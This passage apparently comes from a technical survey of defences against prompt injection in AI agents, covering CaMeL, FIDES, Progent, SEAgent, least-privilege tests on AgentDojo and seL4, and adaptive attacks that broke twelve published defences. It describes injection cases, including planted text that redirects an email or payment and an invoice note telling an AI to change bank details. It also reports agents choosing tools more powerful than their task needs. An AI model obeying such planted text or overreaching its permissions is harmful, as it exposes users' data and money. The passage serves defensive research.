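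The privileged model never reads the email, so instructions in the email cannot reach it. Willison allows it to see the quarantined model's answer only when that answer must come from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then validate the input exactly, by checking that the answer is in the set before showing it to the privileged model.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and worse to use, and a single programming mistake that shows untrusted text to the privileged model defeats it. The summary could also contain hostile advice, such as telling the user to visit an outside website and paste in scrambled text that encodes private data.

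*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes another flaw. The pattern protects the choice of tools but not the values passed to them. If the quarantined model extracts an email address from a hostile document, the privileged model may send a file there without having read the address. CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, keeps the two models and also tracks each value.

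### One request through CaMeL

Suppose the user types "send the report to the address in the meeting notes". CaMeL's privileged model reads only this request and turns it into a program in a restricted form of the language Python. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, shows the code for a similar request. For this one it would look roughly as follows:

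```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address for the report",
                                notes, type=EmailAddress)
report  = read_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one line at a time:

1. It reads the notes and attaches labels to them. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it.
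2. It passes the notes to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address. If the notes contain a planted instruction to use a different address, the model may return the attacker's. That address has the correct form, so validation accepts it.
3. It labels the address as derived from the notes, and therefore as untrusted.
4. It reads the report and labels it with the people who may read it.
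5. Before sending, it runs the policy for the email tool, a short piece of code that examines the call and the labels on its arguments. The policy might require that the recipient is a known contact or is entitled to read the report.
6. If the address passes, the interpreter sends the email. If not, it refuses or asks the user to decide.

The planted instruction reached a model and changed its answer, but it could not add a step to the program, and step 5 stops an unknown outside address. If the planted text instead names a colleague who is entitled to read the report but should not have received it, the report passes the policy check and goes to the wrong person. If the interpreter asks the user about an unfamiliar address, the result depends on whether the user checks it against the notes or just clicks "yes".

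### What CaMeL guarantees, and at what cost

CaMeL makes two guarantees. Text returned by tools cannot add an action that the program doesn't contain, and no tool call goes ahead unless its policy accepts the labels. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. The guarantees also depend on the interpreter and the labels being correct.

Untrusted text can still influence which part of the program runs. If the program chooses between two queries based on a value that a tool returns, whoever controls that value picks the query. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, calls this branch steering. It does not count as a violation of the guarantee, because both queries were in the plan from the start. The guarantee therefore does not protect against a harmful branch that the programmer wrote.

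The second guarantee is only as good as the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a mathematical model of such systems in which changing untrusted data cannot affect any value that tests as trusted. In one of its examples, an email policy requires the subject and body to be trusted but accepts an untrusted recipient. If someone reused that policy for the meeting-notes request, it would allow the report to be sent to the attacker's address, even though every label was correct.

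Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that their approach, CaMeL, "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a rerun in which none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, which supports the security part of that claim. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%) when there was no attack, compared with 59 (61%) for SecureClaw. Under attack, CaMeL completed 31% of tasks and SecureClaw 57%. The rerun connected CaMeL's published code to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have caused some of the failures, so the security result is more reliable than CaMeL's completion rates.

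Writing a plan in advance is also harder for some kinds of agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate software by looking at the screen. The planner has to write the complete plan before the first screenshot, including branches for whatever the screen might show. Making this practical took about as much engineering as building earlier agents of this kind. The adaptation leaves out the policies on data, so it keeps only the first of CaMeL's guarantees.

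CaMeL checks a policy when the program reaches the relevant call, which can be late. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team's agent must obtain approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects this only after a long analysis of the alert. CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL, converts the plan into a diagram of its possible states and uses a program to search every path for a violation before any tool runs. If the search finds one, CaMeLoT describes the path to the planner, which tries again. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole run, such as closing every incident ticket before finishing. It treats loops as if they might repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It cannot check values that don't exist yet, such as which address the notes will contain, so CaMeL still does those checks.

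### Labels on everything the agent reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a related system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed at Microsoft. The planner chooses one action at a time, as in the ordinary agent loop, so FIDES does not require a complete program in advance. The software around the planner tracks labels.

Every piece of data has two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people entitled to read all of them may read the result. For example, if Ann, Ben and Carol may read one document and Ben, Carol and Dan another, a summary of both is for Ben and Carol only. Two basic policies use these labels:

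- A tool call with consequences may go ahead only if trusted data alone has influenced it.
- Data may go out through a channel only if everyone on that channel is entitled to read it.

The planner's context also has a label, so once an ordinary agent reads one untrusted email, its whole context becomes untrusted and the first policy blocks nearly everything it might do next. FIDES avoids this by putting the email in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name, as in the dual-model pattern. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) credits that pattern with making more flexible information-flow control possible in both CaMeL and FIDES.

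Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the email. Suppose a user wants a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer only "yes" or "no" and then show that answer to the planner. A hostile email can still cause a false "yes", but the answer can't carry an instruction. Costa and colleagues' labels rank types by how much they can convey, with yes/no answers at the bottom, choices from a fixed list above them and free text at the top. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes/no answer but refuse an untrusted sentence. The information still adds up over a task, because n choices among k options can convey up to n × log₂ k bits. Twenty yes/no answers can distinguish more than a million cases.

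The formal guarantee for confidential data, called explicit secrecy, is that for any given sequence of steps, confidential data does not pass into anything an outsider can read. It does not cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of steps. For example, if an agent books a public meeting room only when a private file says that a merger is going ahead, the booking reveals the merger even though it contains no text from the file. Preventing this would mean forbidding the agent to write anything public after it has read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

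Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. When FIDES hid untrusted data but enforced no policies, 21 succeeded, and when it also enforced policies, none did. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successes against the full system, but the researchers reclassified them after inspection. Their reasons for reclassifying attacks included that the attack only altered some text without changing the agent's actions or breaching confidentiality. The zero therefore covers only policy breaches, and planted text could still have spoiled an answer.

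The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version completed when there was no attack.

| Version | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack (team chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four groups, completion falls from 84% to 42% when an ordinary agent has to obey the policies, and FIDES raises it to 50%. Some of the remaining failures came from GPT-4o's errors in handling variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Newer models would probably make even fewer such errors, but they still could not complete the tasks that the policies are meant to block.

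### Taking tools away after the first untrusted read

A simpler rule is to remove every dangerous tool as soon as the agent reads something untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves what security this rule provides by comparing the agent with a hypothetical twin that follows the same plan under the same policy gate but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if, whenever an injection lets an attacker tell apart two possible values of the user's private data, some input to the twin would also let the attacker tell them apart. This definition allows intended disclosures. For example, if an assistant's job is to send its user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who gets the availability through an injection learns nothing new.

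Dongol's main result is that an agent is secure in this sense if the gate removes every tool an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores them. The result holds for any plan and any text the attacker writes. It assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the times when the model follows injected instructions are fixed in advance. It covers what an attacker can learn from the content and order of messages, but not from their timing. A computer has checked the whole theory, about 31,600 lines, along with proofs or refutations for 25 example agents.

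Removing tools means that an agent that has to answer an email after reading it can no longer do so. The definition doesn't measure this loss, because the twin loses the same tools, so a gate that refused every call would count as perfectly secure. Dongol also shows that an injection can count as secure even if it reveals an entire secret. Suppose the twin lets an attacker guess the secret once and answers whether the guess is correct. For any two possible secrets, some guess would tell them apart, so the definition allows an injection to reveal the whole secret.

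One alternative is to keep the email tool but require approval. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply and the approval covers whatever the agent sends next. An injected call can use that approval to send private data, and the approval check then blocks the reply the user wanted. If the approval covers only the exact text of the reply, the private data isn't sent, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the data matches the reply. Each approval should therefore cover only a specific message and recipient.

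### Limiting an action by everyone who influenced it

David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. *Conflux* develops this idea formally. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt keep a record of everyone whose information has influenced an action, and permit the action only if each of them could have taken it under the organisation's existing access rules. If X is the set of people who influenced the agent, the actions it may take are

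Permitted(X) = the actions that every person in X is permitted to take

Adding someone to X can only shrink this set. In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in Ben's report. The agent may do this if both Ava and Ben are permitted to update the record. Ben's report may also influence which tool the agent chooses, because the result can never exceed Ben's authority or Ava's. CaMeL would prevent that influence. If an outsider had written the report, the gate would refuse the update without having to detect anything suspicious in the text.

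Under this rule, the order in which an agent reads documents matters. Suppose one action requires Ava's document and only Ava is allowed to take that action, while a second action requires Ben's document and only Ben is allowed to take that one. An agent that reads both documents before acting can take neither action. It can take both if it reads Ava's document and takes her action before reading Ben's document, provided that Ben's action does not depend on Ava's document. If a single action depends on both documents, no order works.

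Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action exceeds the authority of anyone who influenced it, on five conditions:

- Every action passes through the gate.
- The records name everyone who influenced the model, including anyone who merely selected what it would read.
- The gate applies the rule as written.
- The action that takes place is the one the gate checked, under the permissions in force at that moment.
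- The set of influences is known and not empty.

They consider the condition on records the most open to dispute. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system lists only Ava as its author, the record omits the attacker. A mail gateway that forwards one colleague's message and withholds another's also influences the agent, but most systems would not list it.

The theorem concerns only kinds of action, so it does not establish that the amount or the recipient is right. It excludes messages, so it would not cover the request to send the report to the address in the notes. There is also no evidence yet of how much the design reduces the number of tasks completed, because the agent only read data in the AgentDojo runs so far.

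### Hostile requests, bad policies and plans that depend on reading

CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's request as trusted. If a user pastes in text from a stranger, the planner reads it as an instruction and may write a harmful plan, which only the policies can then block. In Anthropic's exercise, an employee was tricked into submitting a hostile prompt. With CaMeL, that prompt would have gone directly to the privileged model. Context minimisation helps in some cases. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database search for current offers and deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

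Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues list this among CaMeL's main limitations, along with the risk that users who see too many approval requests will accept them all. Willison, after two decades of work on application security, admits to not fully understanding Amazon's cloud permissions system, and is nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about policies. Conflux reuses an organisation's existing access rules instead of requiring new policies, but any mistakes in those rules carry over. CaMeLoT can use a language model to translate a requirement written in English into a formal rule. Code then checks that the rule refers to real tools, but not that it matches what the person meant.

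The hardest limitation to overcome is with tasks in which the agent can't know what to do until it has read something. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks in this category. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these by design, because getting an agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file is the aim of an injection attack. If the organisation does trust the file's source, more accurate labels would solve the problem. The remaining tasks need a person to decide, or a way to limit what the agent must learn from its reading to a choice from a short list.

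Coding agents have this difficulty in nearly everything they do. In the parser bug example, nobody can list the necessary edits before opening the code. A plan written beforehand would need steps such as "edit whichever file the model names" or "run whichever command it suggests", which restrict very little. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES both assume tools with a clear meaning, such as sending an email or scheduling a payment. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but it can check little about a tool that runs any command, so a coding agent has to rely more on narrow permissions and its sandbox.

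## Benchmark tests of least privilege

Narrow permissions are simpler to build than CaMeL or FIDES. Researchers have measured how many attacks such permissions stop and how many legitimate tasks they break, mostly on the same benchmark, AgentDojo.

### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulate four settings: an office with email, a calendar and shared files; a team chat on Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. The tools are 74 ordinary program functions that read or change invented data. A single test runs like this:

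1. The benchmark places an attacker's instruction where a stranger could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email.
2. The agent receives a user's request, for instance to pay the bill in a certain file.
3. The agent calls tools to carry out the request, and one of them returns the planted text.
4. When the agent stops, ordinary code inspects the simulated data to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

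Step 4 doesn't use a language model as judge, because planted text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The banking setting has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 pairs. The four settings together have 97 tasks and 629 pairs, but only 27 different attacker goals. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs.

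AgentDojo reports three measures:

- Task success is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Task success under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task and the planted text causes no side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met.

A low attack success rate is weak evidence of security by itself, because the agent may just be unable to carry out the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried.

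AgentDojo also tested a simple form of least privilege. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the model chooses the tools it will need, and the harness removes the others. This cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. It works well because many of the tasks only require reading, while the attacks require sending or changing something. But in 17% of the pairings of a task with an attack, the tools that the task needs are also enough for the attack. The filter also fails when the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has seen the result of an earlier call.

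### The seL4 experiment

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested least privilege with stricter enforcement. seL4 is an unusually small kernel (the core of an operating system), with about 10,000 lines of code. Computer-checked proofs show that, in certain configurations, a program running on it can read or change only what its capabilities allow. Capabilities are unforgeable tokens of the kind Hardy proposed. Alhindi ran the agent as a separate program on seL4, and the kernel blocked any function call for which the agent held no capability.

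The experiment used the model gpt-4o-mini and AgentDojo's banking and Slack settings, which together have 37 tasks and 249 attack pairs. Alhindi ran them all three times in each of two configurations. The agent held capabilities for every function in one configuration, and only for the functions in AgentDojo's reference solution to the task in the other. The prompt listed every function in both, so a fooled model could attempt the same calls in either, and the only difference was whether the kernel let them through.

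| Measure | All capabilities | Only those the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% (358 of 747) | 7% (52 of 747) |
| Range across the three runs | 46–49% | 6–7% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |

Attacks succeeded 52% of the time when the agent ran without seL4, so moving it there made little difference until Alhindi restricted its capabilities.

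Alhindi's conclusion that agents "still complete their tasks" is too generous. It relies on neither drop in completion being statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily miss a real loss of ten percentage points. Some tasks failed because the model tried to call a function that was listed in its prompt but blocked. Hiding those functions might have recovered some of the loss, but it would also have changed the prompt and made the comparison less clean.

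The 7% depends partly on the model, which often fails to complete an attack. To remove this factor, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that does the user's task and then makes every call the attack requires. With all capabilities, the attack succeeded in 248 of the 249 pairs. With only the necessary ones, it succeeded in 67, or 27%. The 27% is the better estimate of what narrow permissions achieve by themselves, because it doesn't depend on how easily a model is fooled. The success rate was higher in banking (32%) than on Slack (20%).

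Every attack that survived used only functions that the user's own task needed. In the runs with the real model, about half of the surviving attacks used the payment function. The agent had this function to pay a bill, and the planted text supplied a different recipient. This capability lets the agent make payments but doesn't restrict who receives them.

These figures are a best case, because real requests don't come with a model solution. They also don't measure whether seL4 is harder to break than other software, because AgentDojo's attacks never target the enforcement itself. An ordinary policy gate that refused the same calls should produce similar figures. Alhindi's prototype ran on an emulated processor, in a build that seL4's proofs do not cover.

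### Permissions across a team

Alhindi also built a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. One agent reads suppliers' email, another checks invoices, a third approves payments, a fourth makes them and a coordinator directs the work. Each agent follows Meta's "Rule of Two", which allows an agent to do at most two of three things: read untrusted input, access private data, and change something or send data out. But the agents pass text to one another. Alhindi wrote a program that traces every path text can take through the team, much like Parisel's map of influence. It showed that untrusted email and private data could both reach four of the five agents, all of which could change something.

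To test this prediction, Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank details. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in 7 of those 23. The attacker received no money, because each invoice had been approved with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small parser that contains no model and returns only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent. Input validation worked because the team needed only four short fields, so a team that had to summarise customers' complaints could not use the same fix. The test covered one team and one hostile email, both of which Alhindi designed.

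### Progent: rules that a model writes

A rule that also covers a tool's arguments could limit who receives a payment. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy gate that enforces such rules, which a language model writes for each task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's to-do email says.

1. From the request alone, the model writes a policy that permits one search, for that email from Alice. The gate refuses any call that no rule permits.
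2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack. The model proposes adding permission to read email, look up the user's Slack name and post there.
3. The agent learns that the Slack name is "alice", and the model proposes limiting posts to that recipient.
4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model that writes the policy, it proposes adding permission to send email.

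After each proposal, a solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change passes only if the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. The change in step 3 passes, but someone has to approve the changes in steps 2 and 4. This guarantees that permissions never grow without approval. It doesn't help the approver see that step 2 is legitimate and step 4 is an attack, since both requests come from text in an email.

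With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and task completion stayed about the same. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The guarantee therefore contributed nothing to the results, and the 1.0% reflects how well GPT-4o writes policies.

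Using the first policy without updates reduced the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion was the safest automatic setting. The rate was zero with a human reviewer, who was assumed to know the risks and reject malicious recipients. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a reviewer would have had a light workload.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's result could cause an update to loosen the policy. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but the approver could still accept the looser policy. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to book a different hotel, because booking a hotel is what the user asked for.

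### SEAgent: rules that people write once

Under mandatory access control, central rules apply to every program, regardless of what the program itself would permit. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents with a system called SEAgent. The system uses a small set of handwritten rules meant to cover all tasks. A language model labels each tool, and a person checks the labels. They record what the tool acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive it is, whether its output is private, and whether its output is trustworthy.

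SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has moved between tools and agents, and checks the graph before each call. One rule blocks any fairly sensitive change once the agent has read unfiltered outside content. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, whereas Progent follows the principle of fail-safe defaults and refuses it.

SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero, but Ji and colleagues measured its effect on legitimate work using other benchmarks. On API-Bank, which has 214 tasks, the agent's accuracy was eight percentage points lower on tasks that needed two tools and four points higher on the rest. SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. Avoiding wrongful blocks would probably be harder on AgentDojo, because more of its tasks require the agent to act on outside content. In one, the agent must invite Dora to Slack using the address on her website,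 and SEAgent's rule against making changes after reading outside content might well block the invitation. Without a completion rate on AgentDojo, the zero attack success rate could partly be a result of blocking legitimate work.

Both false denials on API-Bank occurred when the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this label would also let through attacks planted there.

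The table compares the AgentDojo results. The studies used different models and selections of tasks, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Study | Source of the rules | Attack success before | Attack success after | Effect on task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alhindi | AgentDojo's model solutions | 48% | 7% | Fell from 68% to 58% |
| Shi and colleagues | A language model, for each task | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same |
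| Ji and colleagues | People, once for all tasks | 39.1% | 0% | Not measured on AgentDojo |

### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when there is no attacker. SEAgent's design, by contrast, assumes that an agent exceeds its task only when hostile input prompts it to. Each of the 544 scenarios offers six tools that can each complete the task, but three have more power than it needs. For example, an agent asked to change a setting in a test environment could use a tool made for that environment or an administrator's override. The weaker tools always return a temporary error the first time and work the second time. They count a violation if the agent uses a more powerful tool within five turns while it still has an adequate weaker one left to try.

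Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Errors were the main trigger for GPT-5.2, which chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Since the benchmark makes every weaker tool fail once, the rates would probably be lower where tools are reliable.

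Training models to refuse harmful requests did little to stop them from choosing overly powerful tools. It cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the rate at which that model chose overly powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For a second model, that rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer weaker tools and retry after errors reduced the rate, but by less once tools started to fail.

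Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing with weaker tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and two smaller models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%. Scores on general tests mostly held up. However, in both training and the test, the weaker tools failed once and then worked, so the models may partly have learned that a second try succeeds.

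Even after training, these models took unnecessary power in roughly a fifth to two-fifths of scenarios. Removing the powerful tools would prevent this completely if someone knows in advance that the task doesn't need them.

### Who decides what a task needs?

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that least privilege must cover which tools an agent has, whether the current step needs them, which arguments they may receive, how much data they return, and how much authority passes to a helper agent. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined common agent frameworks and found that by default they control which tools an agent has but do not authorise each call.

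OAuth, the web's usual standard for letting one service act on a user's account at another, has a similar gap. Its permissions cover kinds of operation, such as making transfers, but a task usually calls for one particular transfer. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that dividing the permissions more finely can't solve this, because the amount and recipient come from the task.

Hand-written policies are the easiest to inspect, and planted text cannot change them, but people have to write them before knowing the task. Noyan observes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent every tool its role might ever need. Stricter general rules, like those in SEAgent, may block legitimate work.

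A model can write a policy for each request, but it can misjudge what the request needs. On Agent Security Bench, most attacks that got past Progent's model-written policies used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules stopped all of these attacks. If the model also updates the policy during the task, it has to read text that an attacker may have written.

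Task-derived policies avoid that exposure by setting permissions from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, turns a request into permissions for specific operations. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, which has a model predict what a coding task will need before the model sees any of the project's files. The prediction sets the most authority the agent can have during the task, and helper agents can receive only part or all of that authority. This approach has trouble when the request doesn't mention something the task turns out to need, as with the request about Alice's email, which doesn't mention Slack. After reading the email, the agent must either stop or ask for more permission. *Authorization Architectures* also warns that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user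 intended.

Even a clear request may not have a single correct set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that several sets can each be minimal without any of them containing another. For example, an agent could tell Ben that a meeting has moved by sending an email or by editing the calendar entry. Either permission is enough, and neither includes the other.

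*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) has software make this choice. It arranges permissions in a hierarchy based on OAuth, in which broader permissions include narrower ones, and finds the lowest-cost set that covers the task. This spares users some confirmations, but someone still has to decide whether access to email should cost more than access to the calendar, and two sets may have the same cost. Yang and colleagues avoided such problems because their reviewers discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tool had more power, so their results don't cover the cases in which a policy is hardest to write.

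The approaches can be combined. Noyan proposes a hand-written ceiling for each role, a classifier that narrows it for the task, and a list of forbidden combinations. Progent lets an organisation set fixed rules that the model's policy cannot override. A combination seems more promising than any one approach, because the fixed rules limit the damage when the model misjudges a task.

### Limits of the benchmarks

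AgentDojo's standard attacks use fixed wording. Choosing the best of four versions for each pair of user task and injection task raised the success rate by about ten percentage points. Debenedetti and colleagues wanted researchers to add attacks designed against each new defence, because it is easy to stop one particular attack. Wording matters less when permissions are set in advance. Alhindi's script already makes every call an attack needs, so better wording can't push the rate above 27% on those tasks. Progent is more vulnerable because it lets a model that reads planted text write part of its policy, but three attacks aimed at this weakness raised its attack success rate only slightly.

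The models tested, GPT-4o and gpt-4o-mini, are also old, dating from 2024. When Shi and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without any protection, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%. That is a similar proportional reduction to the one with GPT-4o, but far fewer attacks succeeded to begin with. Newer models may also write better policies and fail fewer tasks because of narrow permissions.

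Each of AgentDojo's tools does one clearly defined thing, so unnecessary ones are easy to identify. The coding agent in *Authority Is Not a String*, however, has only four tools, which read files, write files, edit files and run commands. Most coding tasks need all four, so removing unused tools would achieve little, and the limits have to apply to particular files and commands instead. AgentDojo also starts afresh after each request. In a longer session, planted text could stay in the context until a later request gives the agent the tool that the attacker needs.

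## Attack tests of input filters and trained resistance

Narrow permissions don't stop an attack that uses only the tools the user's task needs, such as a false account number planted in a bill. Developers also try to keep hostile text away from the model, or to get the model to ignore it. These methods cannot stop every attack, because an attacker and an authorised person may write the same words. Attack tests measure how often the methods fail, and the results depend heavily on how hard the testers try.

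### How these defences work

A detection classifier is a model, usually much smaller than the agent's own, that reads incoming text and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. Its developers train it on ordinary text and known attacks. If the estimate is above a chosen threshold, the harness withholds the text or stops the task. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false denials. Anthropic inspects tool results this way before they enter the context, and points out that a small, fast model is enough because it doesn't have to do the agent's reasoning. Classifiers can also judge the agent's proposed actions, which is how some products automate approval.

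In marking, the harness leaves the untrusted text in place but separates it from trusted text with special markers, and a standing instruction specifies which part the model should obey. A related method repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model is less likely to overlook the request. Both methods are easy to add and need no training, but like role labels, they influence the model's behavior without guaranteeing it.

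Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source. They build examples in which two sources conflict, such as a user asking for a summary of an email that demands a payment. They then reward the model for following the higher-ranked source, in this case by summarising the demand without obeying it. With enough examples, the model should apply the ranking to text it has never seen. However, the ranking gives no protection when the hostile text comes from a highly ranked source, such as the user. In Anthropic's exercise with the tricked employee, Claude completed the planned theft of credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

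A few defences rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, they probably came from something it read, not from the user.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

The easiest way to test a defence is to replay a list of known attacks and count how many succeed. But those attacks predate the defence, so none of them is aimed at it. The developers may also have trained the defence on the same or similar attacks, in which case a good score may only mean that it recognises them.

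Suppose a classifier misses ten of 1,000 known attacks in a test, a miss rate of 1%, and those ten share a feature. An attacker who discovers that feature can build it into every new attack, and the classifier may then miss nearly all of them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the attack to the defence in this way, usually over many attempts.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compares research on language-model defences with earlier research on defending image classifiers. For years, researchers published image-classifier defences at leading conferences, and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Researchers in that field learned to demand adaptive tests. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested less well than image defences were a decade earlier, because researchers often reuse fixed lists of attacks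 or run general-purpose attack programs on small budgets.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. Under adaptive attack, the rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12.

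Ten of the twelve address prompt injection:

| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
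| Data Sentinel | Secret check | Every case tested |
| MELON | Secret check | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model. Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against each.

The contrast with fixed attacks is clearest on AgentDojo. Its standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the marking and repetition methods, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate. Those figures alone would suggest that the problem was nearly solved.

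Combining several detectors did not solve the problem either. Three of the four classifiers are built in much the same way, with small differences in size and training data, so they may well miss the same attacks. Many of the successful attacks did not look harmful out of context, and a classifier strict enough to catch them would block a lot of legitimate text. The classifiers already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

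Nasr and colleagues also explain why training a model on a fixed collection of attacks works poorly. In research on image models, training produced meaningful resistance only when new attacks were continually generated against the model as it changed, and even then the model resisted only the kinds of attack used in training.

These percentages shouldn't be used to rank the defences, because each test followed the defence's original evaluation and the tasks therefore differed. The tests of StruQ and Data Sentinel, for example, did not involve an agent with tools. The attackers also had large computing budgets, and the automated attacks on classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger who plants text in an email normally would not. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence can be broken and deliberately did not measure how much effort it takes.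 Their results show that these defences fail against a determined, well-equipped attacker, but not how much they slow down an ordinary one.

### Public competitions

People are still better than programs at finding some attacks. As part of the study, Nasr and colleagues ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges, each of which set a task from AgentDojo, with various models and defences.

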